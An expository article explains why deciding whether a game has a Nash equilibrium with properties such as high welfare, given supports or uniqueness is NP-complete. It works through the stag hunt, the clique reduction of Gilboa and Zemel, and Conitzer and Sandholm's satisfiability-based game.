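# The computational complexity of finding Nash equilibria with additional properties

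## What does it mean to ask for an equilibrium with an extra property?

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Many games have several, and the players may do well in one and badly in another. People who use game theory to give advice or predict behaviour therefore often want an equilibrium with an extra property, such as one that has a high total payoff or avoids a certain strategy. They may also want to know whether there is only one equilibrium. We can use computational complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, to determine how hard these problems are.

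The difficulty matters only for some uses of the concept. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, give the example of a biological system, which can settle into a steady state without anyone calculating it. But economists often treat an equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement that the players negotiate or an adviser recommends. A person or machine then has to compute it in limited time.

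### Games, strategies and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each player, and a table of every player's payoff for each combination of pure strategies. A two-player game is called a bimatrix game because its table can be written as two matrices, A for the row player and B for the column player. If the row player picks row i and the column player picks column j, they receive A_ij and B_ij respectively. The payoffs are rational numbers, so a computer can store the game exactly.

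The stag hunt is a small example. Two hunters each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to go after a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them. In the table below, player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is symmetric, which means that the two players have the same strategies and that exchanging their roles changes nothing.

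A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. The players randomise independently, so if player 1 uses the probabilities x and player 2 the probabilities y, the combination (i, j) comes up with probability x_i·y_j. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of x_i·y_j·A_ij over all i and j. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if x gives player 1 the highest expected payoff available against y, and y does the same for player 2 against x.

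To check this condition, we only need to consider pure deviations. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in its support, so no mixed deviation can beat the best pure one. For the same reason, every pure strategy in the support of an equilibrium strategy must be a best response. If one of them did worse than another pure strategy, the player could gain by moving probability to the better one.

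Suppose, then, that the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q. Hunting stag yields 4q on average, and hunting hare yields 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. Stag is better when q is above 2/3 and hare is better when q is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the two are equal, and only then is a hunter willing to randomise. This leaves three equilibria:

- Both hunt stag. Each receives 4, and the social welfare, the sum of the players' expected payoffs, is 8.
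- Both hunt hare. Each receives 2, and the welfare is 4.
- Both hunt stag with probability 2/3. Each receives 8/3, and the welfare is 16/3. The hunters make different choices four times in nine.

The best equilibrium is worth twice as much as the worst. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player in such a game receives the same expected payoff in every equilibrium (Roughgarden, 2018, *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*), so there is no better-paying equilibrium to look for. In general bimatrix games, a player's expected payoff can differ between equilibria.

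### The properties people ask for

Does the stag hunt have an equilibrium with welfare at least 6? Yes: both hunt stag. Does it have one with welfare at least 9? No, and to be sure of that one has to know something about all the equilibria. A Nash equilibrium that must also satisfy a stated property is a constrained equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel posed six questions of this type, about payoffs, uniqueness, required and forbidden strategies, and the largest and smallest supports. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, added Pareto optimality and stability against coalitions. The main families look like this in the stag hunt:

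| Property | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Is there an equilibrium with welfare at least 6? | Yes: both stag |
| Payoff of the worst-off player | Is there one in which each player gets at least 3? | Yes: both stag |
| Required strategy | Is there one in which player 1 sometimes hunts hare? | Yes: both hare, or the mixed one |
| Forbidden strategy | Is there one in which nobody ever hunts stag? | Yes: both hare |
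| Support size | Is there one in which each player uses two pure strategies? | Yes: the mixed one |
| Uniqueness | Is there exactly one equilibrium? | No: there are three |
| Pareto optimality | Is there one that no other outcome improves on? | Yes: both stag |
| Stability against coalitions | Is there one from which no group gains by moving together? | Yes: both stag |
| Two properties at once | Is there one with welfare at least 6 in which player 1 sometimes hunts hare? | No |

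The egalitarian welfare of an equilibrium is the payoff of the worst-off player. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no distribution over outcomes gives one player more without giving another less. It is strong, or stable against coalitions, if no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. In the stag hunt, the outcome where both players hunt hare is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both would gain by switching to stag together.

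Unlike the hunters, the players in an example from Roughgarden disagree about which equilibrium is best, so a request for a "good" equilibrium has to specify what "good" means. Alice prefers Italian food and Bob prefers Thai, but each would rather eat together than alone. Alice and Bob get payoffs of 2 and 1 if both choose Italian, 1 and 2 if both choose Thai, and 0 each if they go to different restaurants. The two pure equilibria have the same welfare, 3, so a welfare threshold cannot separate them, but requiring that Alice get at least 2 leaves only the Italian one. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses their preferred restaurant with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

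### From a guaranteed answer to a yes/no question

Nash's proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, by which a continuous map from a suitable space to itself must leave some point unchanged. The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that it has any particular property. A game therefore always has an equilibrium to find, but it may not have one with, for example, welfare at least 9. An algorithm that searches for such an equilibrium must correctly report when there is none.

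Complexity theorists distinguish four forms that such a request can take:

- A decision problem asks for yes or no: is there an equilibrium with welfare at least 6?
- A search problem asks for the equilibrium itself.
- An optimisation problem asks for the best value, which in the stag hunt is 8.
- A counting problem asks how many equilibria there are, which in the stag hunt is three.

The first three forms are closely linked. A fast method for the decision problem could be used to find the highest welfare in a bimatrix game by binary search on the threshold. If the method also accepted forbidden strategies, it could be used to find a good equilibrium. One would go through the pure strategies one at a time, ask whether a good equilibrium remains without each strategy, and discard the strategy if the answer is yes. In the stag hunt with threshold 6, four such questions discard hare for both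 players and keep stag. The remaining strategies form the support of a good equilibrium, and computing the probabilities from the supports is easy in a bimatrix game. Hardness results usually concern the yes/no question because, if it is hard, the search and optimisation problems are hard too.

### The complexity classes

An algorithm counts as efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input length. P is the class of yes/no problems that have a polynomial-time algorithm. Linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, takes polynomial time. Roughgarden shows how to use it to find an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game.

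NP is the class of yes/no problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether one can choose truth values for variables that make a given logical formula true. Conitzer and Sandholm use the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃). Setting x₁ false, x₂ true and x₃ false satisfies it, which is easy to check. If one adds the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), no assignment satisfies the formula.

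For most questions about constrained equilibria of bimatrix games, the supports of the two players' strategies are a certificate of this kind. Given the supports, the remaining conditions are linear, and a linear program can check them. In the stag hunt, if both players use both strategies, only the equation 4q = 2 + q remains to be solved. The hard part is finding the right supports. If each player has n pure strategies, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs of supports, which is nine in the stag hunt and about 10³⁰ when each player has 50 strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm note that algorithms that guess supports are often quite fast in practice but take exponential time on some games.

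coNP is the mirror image of NP: here the no-answers have short certificates. "Does this bimatrix game have a unique equilibrium?" belongs to coNP, since two different equilibria prove that the answer is no. Most researchers expect that NP and coNP differ, because a formula that no assignment satisfies does not seem to have a short proof of that fact in general.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an instance has, where a computer can check each solution quickly. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is an example. An exact count also settles whether the number is zero, so counting is at least as hard as deciding.

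Theorists compare problems using polynomial-time reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that translates any instance of A into an instance of B whose answer can easily be converted into the answer to A. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, so reducing SAT to a question about equilibria shows that the question is NP-hard.

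These are conditional statements. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, and whether P = NP was still an open question on 28 November 2026, when The News International published *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). NP-hardness also doesn't give a specific running time. For that, researchers long relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each clause, requires time 2^(cn) on n variables for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm is far from polynomial time and gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. NP-completeness results still stand. Lower bounds that depended on the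 hypothesis have lost their support, though some may still be true.

### Finding any equilibrium at all

Another class, PPAD, covers search problems that always have a solution. Christos Papadimitriou introduced it in the early 1990s and defined it by a problem called End-of-the-Line. The input describes a directed graph in which every vertex has at most one predecessor and at most one successor, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The graph may have 2ⁿ vertices, too many to list, so the input instead contains two small circuits that compute the successor and predecessor of any vertex. Given one vertex where a path starts, the task is to find another vertex where some path starts or ends. A solution must exist because the path from the given vertex has to end somewhere. Following that path to its end may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always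 works.

Equilibria of bimatrix games fit this description. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, from the 1960s, finds one by following a path of this sort from a known starting point, but the path is exponentially long for some games. For decades there was reason to hope for a faster algorithm, because bimatrix games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, and because Lemke–Howson resembles the simplex method for linear programming, which turned out to be in P.

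*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) proved that finding one Nash equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-complete. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had already shown this for four or more players, allowing tiny errors, and others had extended it to three. The proofs build a game whose mixed-strategy probabilities encode the values inside a circuit. The equilibrium conditions make these values match the outputs of logical and arithmetic gates, so any equilibrium gives a solution to the original PPAD problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix equilibria would therefore yield one for every problem in PPAD, including computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions.

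This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since researchers know much less about PPAD than about NP. Roughgarden cites some independent support from results showing that PPAD is hard if certain strong cryptographic assumptions hold.

Megiddo and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a bimatrix game cannot be NP-hard unless NP = coNP. Their argument, as Roughgarden presents it, starts by supposing that SAT reduces to finding an equilibrium. Then one fast procedure would turn each formula into a game, and a second would turn any equilibrium of that game into a satisfying assignment or, if the formula has none, into the word "no". The game built from an unsatisfiable formula still has an equilibrium, because every game does, and in a bimatrix game at least one equilibrium has a short exact description. Anyone given that equilibrium could rebuild the game from the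 formula, check the equilibrium, run the second procedure and see it output "no". Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short certificate that it is unsatisfiable, and NP would equal coNP.

The argument against NP-hardness relies on the fact that an equilibrium always exists. An equilibrium with a required property may not exist, and if no equilibrium has welfare at least 9, then no equilibrium can serve as the certificate. The argument therefore no longer applies, and Gilboa and Zemel showed that many questions about equilibria with extra properties are NP-hard.

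Pure equilibria, in which no player randomises, show the same pattern. In a normal-form game they are easy to find, since one can check each cell of the table (four in the stag hunt). Checking every cell is no longer feasible when a game has too many players to write the table out and comes in a compressed description instead. For such games, *Avoiding the Worst* (2026) lists the known results that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete and that counting pure equilibria is #P-complete. In potential games, which always have a pure equilibrium, finding one is complete for PLS, a class that, like PPAD, contains only search problems with a guaranteed solution.

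### Constraints on the equilibrium and constraints on deviations

All the properties above restrict which equilibria the user accepts, but players can still deviate to any strategy. Other work restricts the deviations themselves. The two kinds of restriction are easy to confuse because both are called "constraints". *The Computational Complexity of Equilibria with Strategic Constraints* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2023) discusses both.

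One of their constraints is that the players' supports must not overlap. In the stag hunt, this leaves only the outcomes in which one player hunts stag and the other hare. Neither is a Nash equilibrium, because the stag hunter gets 0 and would get 2 by switching to hare, and the hare hunter gets 3 and would get 4 by switching to stag. So the game has no Nash equilibrium with disjoint supports. If the constraint also applied to deviations, neither player could switch to a strategy the other is using. Both outcomes would then be equilibria, even though each hunter would still prefer to switch. Restricting deviations can only add equilibria, since it removes reasons to switch.

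Requiring an extra property can also change the complexity. Kapron and Samieefar proved that deciding whether a bimatrix game has a Nash equilibrium with disjoint supports is NP-complete. They also studied a rule that requires the two players' strategies to be a minimum distance apart, even when a player deviates. For some distances, finding an equilibrium under this rule is PPAD-hard, and with one further assumption it is in PPAD, so a solution is again guaranteed to exist. Games in which each player's permitted strategies depend on what the others do are called generalized games. They have been important in economics since Arrow and Debreu's 1954 work, and Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) study their complexity in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*.

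The term "constrained equilibrium" is not used uniformly. Kapron and Samieefar reserve it for the case where deviations are restricted. From here on, it means a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by any deviation alone, that also has the requested property.

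## Why is finding a good equilibrium NP-complete with two players?

The problem is to decide whether a given bimatrix game has a Nash equilibrium with social welfare at least w. To prove that this problem is NP-complete, one has to show that it is in NP and that a known NP-complete problem reduces to it.

### Checking a proposed pair of supports

The two players' supports, S₁ and S₂, serve as the certificate. To check them, we look for the probabilities x_i and y_j, together with two more numbers, v₁ and v₂, that stand for the players' equilibrium payoffs. Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005), in *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, wrote out the conditions that these numbers must meet. With two players they are:

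- For every row i in S₁, the sum of A_ij·y_j over all j equals v₁.
- For every row i outside S₁, the same sum is at most v₁.
- For every column j in S₂, the sum of B_ij·x_i over all i equals v₂.
- For every column j outside S₂, the same sum is at most v₂.
- The x_i are at least 0, add up to 1, and are 0 outside S₁. The y_j are at least 0, add up to 1, and are 0 outside S₂.

Together, the equalities and inequalities rule out every profitable pure deviation. They are linear because the payoffs A_ij and B_ij are known and no condition multiplies two unknowns, so we can use linear programming to find a solution or determine that none exists.

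We can write the welfare target as the linear constraint v₁ + v₂ ≥ w, because the conditions already force v₁ and v₂ to equal the players' payoffs. This avoids the formula for expected social welfare, the sum of x_i·y_j·(A_ij + B_ij), which multiplies unknowns together. For a target on the worst-off player's payoff, we require v₁ ≥ w and v₂ ≥ w.

In the stag hunt with a target of 6, suppose the certificate lists both strategies for each player. If player 2 hunts stag with probability y, the equalities for player 1 are 4y = v₁ and 3y + 2(1 − y) = v₁. These and the matching equalities for player 2 hold only at the mixed equilibrium. Its total payoff is 16/3, which is below 6, so the linear program with the target has no solution. If the certificate instead lists only stag for each player, then v₁ = 4, the inequality for hare holds because 3 ≤ 4, and the total payoff of 8 meets the target.

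Gilboa and Zemel also checked that the numbers don't get too long to write down. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose fractions are not much longer than the input. The equilibrium itself could therefore serve as the certificate.

Porter and colleagues point out that their conditions allow a strategy in S₁ to have probability zero. This is harmless when the target concerns payoffs, because the solution is still an equilibrium. But an equilibrium in which player 1 sometimes plays row i requires x_i > 0, and standard linear programming does not handle strict inequalities. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) raises this difficulty for equilibria that give a player a payoff strictly below some amount. A simple remedy is to maximise x_i subject to the other conditions and check whether the maximum is positive.

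The welfare question is therefore in NP. Two reductions show that it is also NP-hard, so no method of choosing the supports runs in polynomial time on every game unless P = NP.

### Hiding a clique in a game

Gilboa and Zemel gave the first of these reductions in 1989, starting from the clique problem, which is NP-complete. A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges, and a clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined. Given a graph with n vertices and a number k, the problem is to decide whether the graph has a clique of size k.

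In the game that they built from the graph, each player has two strategies for every vertex i, which we can call "name i" and "guess i". The payoffs use a small bonus ε = 1/(nk) and a large penalty M = nk²:

| | Player 2 names j | Player 2 guesses j |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names i** | Both get 1 + ε if i = j, 1 if an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise | If i = j, player 1 gets −M and player 2 gets k. Otherwise both get 0 |
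| **Player 1 guesses i** | If i = j, player 1 gets k and player 2 gets −M. Otherwise both get 0 | Both get 0 |

The claim is that this game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least 1 + ε/k exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

If player 2 names some vertex with probability q, player 1 can guess that vertex and earn kq, which is more than 1 when q is above 1/k. A player must therefore spread their probability over at least k vertices to avoid being predictable. But the players earn the bonus ε only when they name the same vertex, which happens less often the more vertices they use. The threshold 1 + ε/k is just high enough that they cannot reach it with more than k vertices.

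For one direction of the proof, suppose the graph has a clique of size k and both players name each of its vertices with probability 1/k. They name the same vertex with probability 1/k and each get 1 + ε. Otherwise they name two joined vertices and each get 1, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + ε/k. Naming a vertex outside the clique earns at most 1, guessing a vertex in the clique earns k·(1/k) = 1, and guessing any other vertex earns 0. These are all less than 1 + ε/k, so neither player gains by deviating and this is an equilibrium.

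For instance, take four vertices with edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and let k = 3. Then ε = 1/12, M = 36 and the threshold is 37/36. If both players spread their probability evenly over vertices 1, 2 and 3, each gets (13/12 + 1 + 1)/3 = 37/36. If they used only vertices 1 and 2, with probability 1/2 each, they would get more, (13/12 + 1)/2 = 25/24. But that is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to guessing vertex 1 would earn 3/2.

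For the other direction, suppose some equilibrium gives each player at least 1 + ε/k. Every strategy in a player's support earns that player's equilibrium payoff, so it earns at least 1 + ε/k. Gilboa and Zemel derived three claims from this.

The first claim is that guesses are very rare. Suppose player 1 guesses vertex i with probability g > 0. This guess earns something only if player 2 names i, so player 2 must sometimes name i, and naming i must earn player 2 at least 1 + ε/k on average. Naming a vertex never earns more than 1 + ε, and player 1's guesses of i reduce the average by M·g. So 1 + ε − M·g is at least 1 + ε/k, and g is less than ε/M, or 1/(nkM). Over all n vertices, a player's guesses have a total probability below 1/(kM), which is 1/108 in the example.

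The second claim is that each player names at least k different vertices. If player 2 named fewer, almost all of player 2's probability would fall on at most k − 1 vertices, so one of them would have probability greater than (1 − 1/(kM))/(k − 1). In the example, player 2 would name some vertex with probability above 0.495. Player 1 could earn more than 1.48 by guessing that vertex, but at most 1 + 1/12 by naming one. Guessing also earns more than naming for larger n and k. Player 1 would therefore never name a vertex, which is impossible because guesses are rare.

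Third, if player 1 names vertex i with positive probability, then player 2 names i with probability at least 1/k. Only a match gives a payoff above 1, so if player 2 names i with probability q, player 1's expected payoff from naming i is at most 1 + εq. That payoff must be at least 1 + ε/k, so q is at least 1/k. The same holds with the players exchanged.

Player 1 therefore names at least k vertices, and player 2 names each of those with probability at least 1/k. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are exactly k such vertices, and player 2 names each with probability exactly 1/k and never guesses. The same argument applies to player 1, and both players use the same k vertices. When player 1 names one of them, the match contributes (1 + ε)/k to player 1's expected payoff. For that payoff to reach 1 + ε/k, each of the other k − 1 vertices has to contribute a full 1/k, which it does only if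 an edge joins it to the named vertex. This holds whichever of the k vertices player 1 names, so they form a clique.

It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether both players can get a given payoff in equilibrium. *Simple complexity from imitation games* (McLennan and Tourky, 2010) later gave simpler proofs of refined versions of these results, using games in which player 2 only wants to choose the same pure strategy as player 1.

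If the graph has no clique of size k, this game still has equilibria, and the proof shows only that at least one player falls short of the threshold in each of them. That is not enough to prove their result about uniqueness, so Gilboa and Zemel gave each player an additional strategy. It guarantees the player 1 + ε/k and leaves the opponent with −M unless the opponent chooses it too. Both players choosing it is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one exactly when the graph has no clique of size k.

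### From a formula to a game

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm built a reduction from satisfiability around a similar fallback strategy. They gave the first version in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), and later changed the payoffs so that the same game would also show how hard it is to approximate the best equilibrium. The payoffs below are the later ones.

The input is a logical formula with n variables that joins a number of clauses with "and". Each clause joins some literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. In the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), there are two variables, four possible literals and two clauses. Both players in the game have the same strategies:

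- one for each literal, written +x₁, −x₁, +x₂, −x₂ and so on
- one for each variable, written V₁, V₂ and so on
- one for each clause, written C₁, C₂ and so on
- a fallback strategy, f

With m clauses this makes 3n + m + 1 strategies for each player, so a computer can write out the game quickly. The game is symmetric, and a player's payoff depends on their own strategy and the opponent's as follows:

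| Own strategy | Opponent plays a literal | Opponent plays a variable or clause | Opponent plays f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Literal** | n − 4 if the two literals contradict each other, otherwise n − 1 | n − 4 | 0 |
| **Variable** | 0 if the literal belongs to this variable, otherwise n | n − 4 | 0 |
| **Clause** | 0 if the literal occurs in this clause, otherwise n | n − 4 | 0 |
| **f** | n − 1 | n − 1 | ε |

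The number ε is positive and smaller than n − 1. It has nothing to do with the bonus in the clique game.

We can read a literal strategy as the claim that the literal is true. If both players only play literals and never contradict each other, each gets n − 1. The remaining strategies let a player profit when the opponent's literals do not amount to a satisfying assignment:

- V₁ pays n unless the opponent plays +x₁ or −x₁. On average it pays more than n − 1 if the opponent plays these two literals with a total probability below 1/n. An opponent who neglects a variable is therefore open to a deviation.
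- C₁ works in the same way for the literals in the first clause. It pays a full n against an opponent who never plays any of them, as happens when the opponent's assignment fails to satisfy that clause.
- f pays n − 1 against anything except f. A player who is earning less than that can switch to f, so it punishes contradictions between the players. It also makes variable and clause strategies useless in equilibrium, because they leave too little for the players to share.

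### The example with nine strategies

Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate the construction with the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂), whose clauses we call C₁ and C₂. The formula is true exactly when x₁ and x₂ have the same value. Since n = 2, the payoffs n, n − 1 and n − 4 are 2, 1 and −2. The table below gives the payoffs of player 1, who chooses the row. The game is symmetric, so swapping the row and the column gives player 2's payoff.

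| | +x₁ | −x₁ | +x₂ | −x₂ | V₁ | V₂ | C₁ | C₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+x₁** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **−x₁** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **+x₂** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **−x₂** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **V₁** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **V₂** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
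| **C₁** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ε |

The game has exactly three equilibria:

- Both players play +x₁ and +x₂ with probability 1/2 each, and each gets 1.
- Both players play −x₁ and −x₂ with probability 1/2 each, and each gets 1.
- Both players play f, and each gets ε.

To check the equilibrium in which both variables are true, suppose that player 2 plays +x₁ and +x₂ with probability 1/2 each. Player 1's options are then worth:

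| Player 1 plays | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| +x₁ or +x₂ | ½·1 + ½·1 | 1 |
| −x₁ | ½·(−2) + ½·1 | −½ |
| −x₂ | ½·1 + ½·(−2) | −½ |
| V₁ | ½·0 + ½·2 | 1 |
| V₂ | ½·2 + ½·0 | 1 |
| C₁ | ½·0 + ½·2 | 1 |
| C₂ | ½·2 + ½·0 | 1 |
| f | ½·1 + ½·1 | 1 |

No strategy earns player 1 more than 1, so player 1 has no reason to deviate, and by symmetry neither does player 2. But several deviations also earn exactly 1. Player 1 could switch to f and still get 1, and player 2 would then get 0.

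The assignment that makes x₁ true and x₂ false does not satisfy the formula. If both players play +x₁ and −x₂ with probability 1/2 each, each player again gets 1. But neither literal occurs in C₂, so a player who switches to C₂ gets 2, which means this profile is not an equilibrium.

### Why the equilibria match the satisfying assignments

Conitzer and Sandholm prove in Theorem 1 that the same holds for every formula. Each satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in which both players play each of its n true literals with probability 1/n and each get a payoff of n − 1. In the only other equilibrium, both players play f.

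To see that a satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium, suppose the opponent plays each of the n true literals with probability 1/n, and compare the possible replies:

- Any of the true literals earns n − 1, because it never contradicts the opponent.
- The negation of a true literal earns n − 4 with probability 1/n and n − 1 otherwise. The average is n − 1 − 3/n.
- A variable strategy earns 0 with probability 1/n, when the opponent plays that variable's literal, and n otherwise. The average is n − 1.
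- A clause strategy earns n − t on average, where t is the number of literals in the clause that the assignment makes true. The assignment satisfies every clause, so t is at least 1 and the average is at most n − 1.
- f earns n − 1.

No reply earns more than n − 1. Both players choosing f is also an equilibrium, since a player who switches from f while the opponent still plays it gets 0 instead of ε.

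Proving that there are no other equilibria takes longer. The argument rules out one group of strategies after another until only satisfying assignments remain.

If one player always plays f, the other's only best response is f, which leads to the fallback equilibrium. So from now on we assume that neither player always plays f.

The next step rules out variable and clause strategies. When neither player plays f, the two payoffs total at most 2n − 2 if both play literals, and at most n + (n − 4) = 2n − 4 if either plays a variable or clause strategy. In the example, V₂ against +x₁ gives one player 2 and the other −2. So if either player ever used such a strategy, the expected total in the outcomes without f would be below 2n − 2, and at least one player would average less than n − 1 in those outcomes. That player would do better by always playing f, which gives n − 1 whenever the opponent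 does not play f, and ε instead of 0 whenever the opponent does. The profile therefore was not an equilibrium.

This leaves literals and f. If one player sometimes plays f, the other strictly prefers f to every literal, because f gives at least as high a payoff against literals and a higher one against f. The other player would then always play f, and we have already dealt with that case. So in any remaining equilibrium both players play only literals, and neither can get more than n − 1.

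Each player must give every variable the same total probability. If a player's two literals for some variable had a total probability p below 1/n, the opponent could play that variable's strategy and earn n(1 − p), which is more than n − 1. In the example, if both players always play +x₁, they get 1 each, but either could earn 2 by switching to V₂. Since the n totals add up to 1, each must be exactly 1/n.

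The players must also agree on which literal of each variable to play. If player 1 sometimes plays a literal and player 2 sometimes plays its negation, both players' average payoffs fall below n − 1, and each would gain by switching to f. In the example, playing all four literals with probability 1/4 would give each variable the right weight, but each player would get only (1 + 1 + 1 − 2)/4 = 1/4, while f would earn 1. So if player 1 ever plays +x₁, player 2 never plays −x₁ and must put the full 1/n on +x₁. Player 1 then cannot play −x₁ either. Both players therefore choose the same literal for each variable and play it with probability 1/n, which describes an assignment of truth values.

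Finally, the assignment must satisfy the formula. If it failed to satisfy some clause, neither player would ever play a literal in that clause. A player could then earn n instead of n − 1 by switching to that clause's strategy, as with C₂ in the example, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium.

Adding a single clause to a formula can remove the good equilibrium from its game. The three-variable formula from the previous section, (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃), has one satisfying assignment, with x₁ false, x₂ true and x₃ false. Its game has 13 strategies for each player and two equilibria. In the good equilibrium, both players play −x₁, +x₂ and −x₃ with probability 1/3 each and get 2. Adding the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) makes the formula unsatisfiable and gives each player a 14th strategy. The new strategy earns 3 against the old mixture, because −x₁,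 +x₂ and −x₃ do not occur in the new clause. The old mixture is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and only the fallback remains.

### One reduction for many questions

The game thus always has an equilibrium worth ε to each player, and it has others, worth n − 1 to each, if and only if the formula is satisfiable. We can therefore test whether a formula is satisfiable by writing out its game and checking whether some equilibrium has welfare at least 2n − 2. Together with the support certificate, this proves that the welfare question is NP-complete.

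Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in 2002 that the question remains hard even if w is the highest total payoff anywhere in the game. That total is easy to read off the payoff table, so the difficulty lies in deciding whether any equilibrium reaches it.

Besides welfare, the reduction works for any property that the equilibria from satisfying assignments have and the fallback equilibrium lacks, such as a minimum payoff for the worst-off player. Conitzer and Sandholm derived a list of results this way. The reduction does not work for a property that the fallback shares. For example, neither player randomises in the fallback, so every one of these games has a pure equilibrium, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

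The reduction also doesn't directly show how hard it is to find an arbitrary equilibrium. That task is trivial in these games, because both players choosing f is always an equilibrium. The only difficulty is deciding whether a better one exists.

Now that the Exponential Time Hypothesis has been refuted, a lower bound on the running time has to rest on another conjecture. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) consider a weaker conjecture still plausible, namely that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. Since the number of strategies in Conitzer and Sandholm's game is at most proportional to the size of the formula, this conjecture would imply a similar bound for the welfare question in terms of the number of strategies.

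The welfare question is hard even without payoffs such as n − 4. In *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019) proved that it and many other questions remain NP-hard in symmetric games where every payoff is 0 or 1. Abbott, Kane and Valiant had already shown how to turn any bimatrix game into one with only these payoffs, and how to convert an equilibrium of the new game back into one of the original. But their method does not guarantee that the equilibria keep properties such as high welfare, so Bilò and Mavronicolas could not simply apply it to Conitzer and Sandholm's game and designed a new reduction instead.

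Their reduction also replaces the single fallback strategy f with a small fixed game, called a gadget, whose equilibria all lack the property in question. The gadget's equilibria always remain equilibria of the full game, and additional ones appear exactly when the formula is satisfiable. To study a different property, one can change only the gadget, provided that the additional equilibria have the property. For instance, if the gadget has exactly five equilibria, the full game has more than five exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has more than five equilibria.

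## Which properties make the problem hard, and which leave it easy?

With two players, almost every question about constrained equilibria is NP-complete. Most of these results follow from the satisfiability game, because the equilibria from satisfying assignments have the property in question, but the fallback equilibrium, in which both players play f, does not. The table gives the complexity of the main questions about a bimatrix game.

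| Question | Complexity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an equilibrium in which each player gets at least w? | NP-complete | A satisfying assignment gives each player n − 1, the fallback only ε |
| Is there one in which player 1 sometimes plays a given strategy? | NP-complete | Player 1 plays +x₁ only if a satisfying assignment makes x₁ true |
| Is there one in which player 1 never plays a given strategy? | NP-complete | Only the equilibria from satisfying assignments avoid f |
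| Is there one in which each player uses at least k strategies? | NP-complete | A satisfying assignment uses n strategies, the fallback one |
| Is there one in which each player uses at most k strategies? | NP-complete | The set cover problem reduces to it, even in zero-sum games |
| Is there a Pareto-optimal equilibrium? | NP-complete | Satisfying assignments reach the highest total payoff in the game |
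| Is there a strong equilibrium? | NP-complete | Both players would gain by leaving the fallback together |
| Is there more than one equilibrium? | NP-complete | Any equilibrium besides the fallback needs a satisfying assignment |
| Is there exactly one equilibrium? | coNP-complete | This is the opposite of the question above |
| How many equilibria are there? | #P-hard | The number is one more than the number of satisfying assignments |
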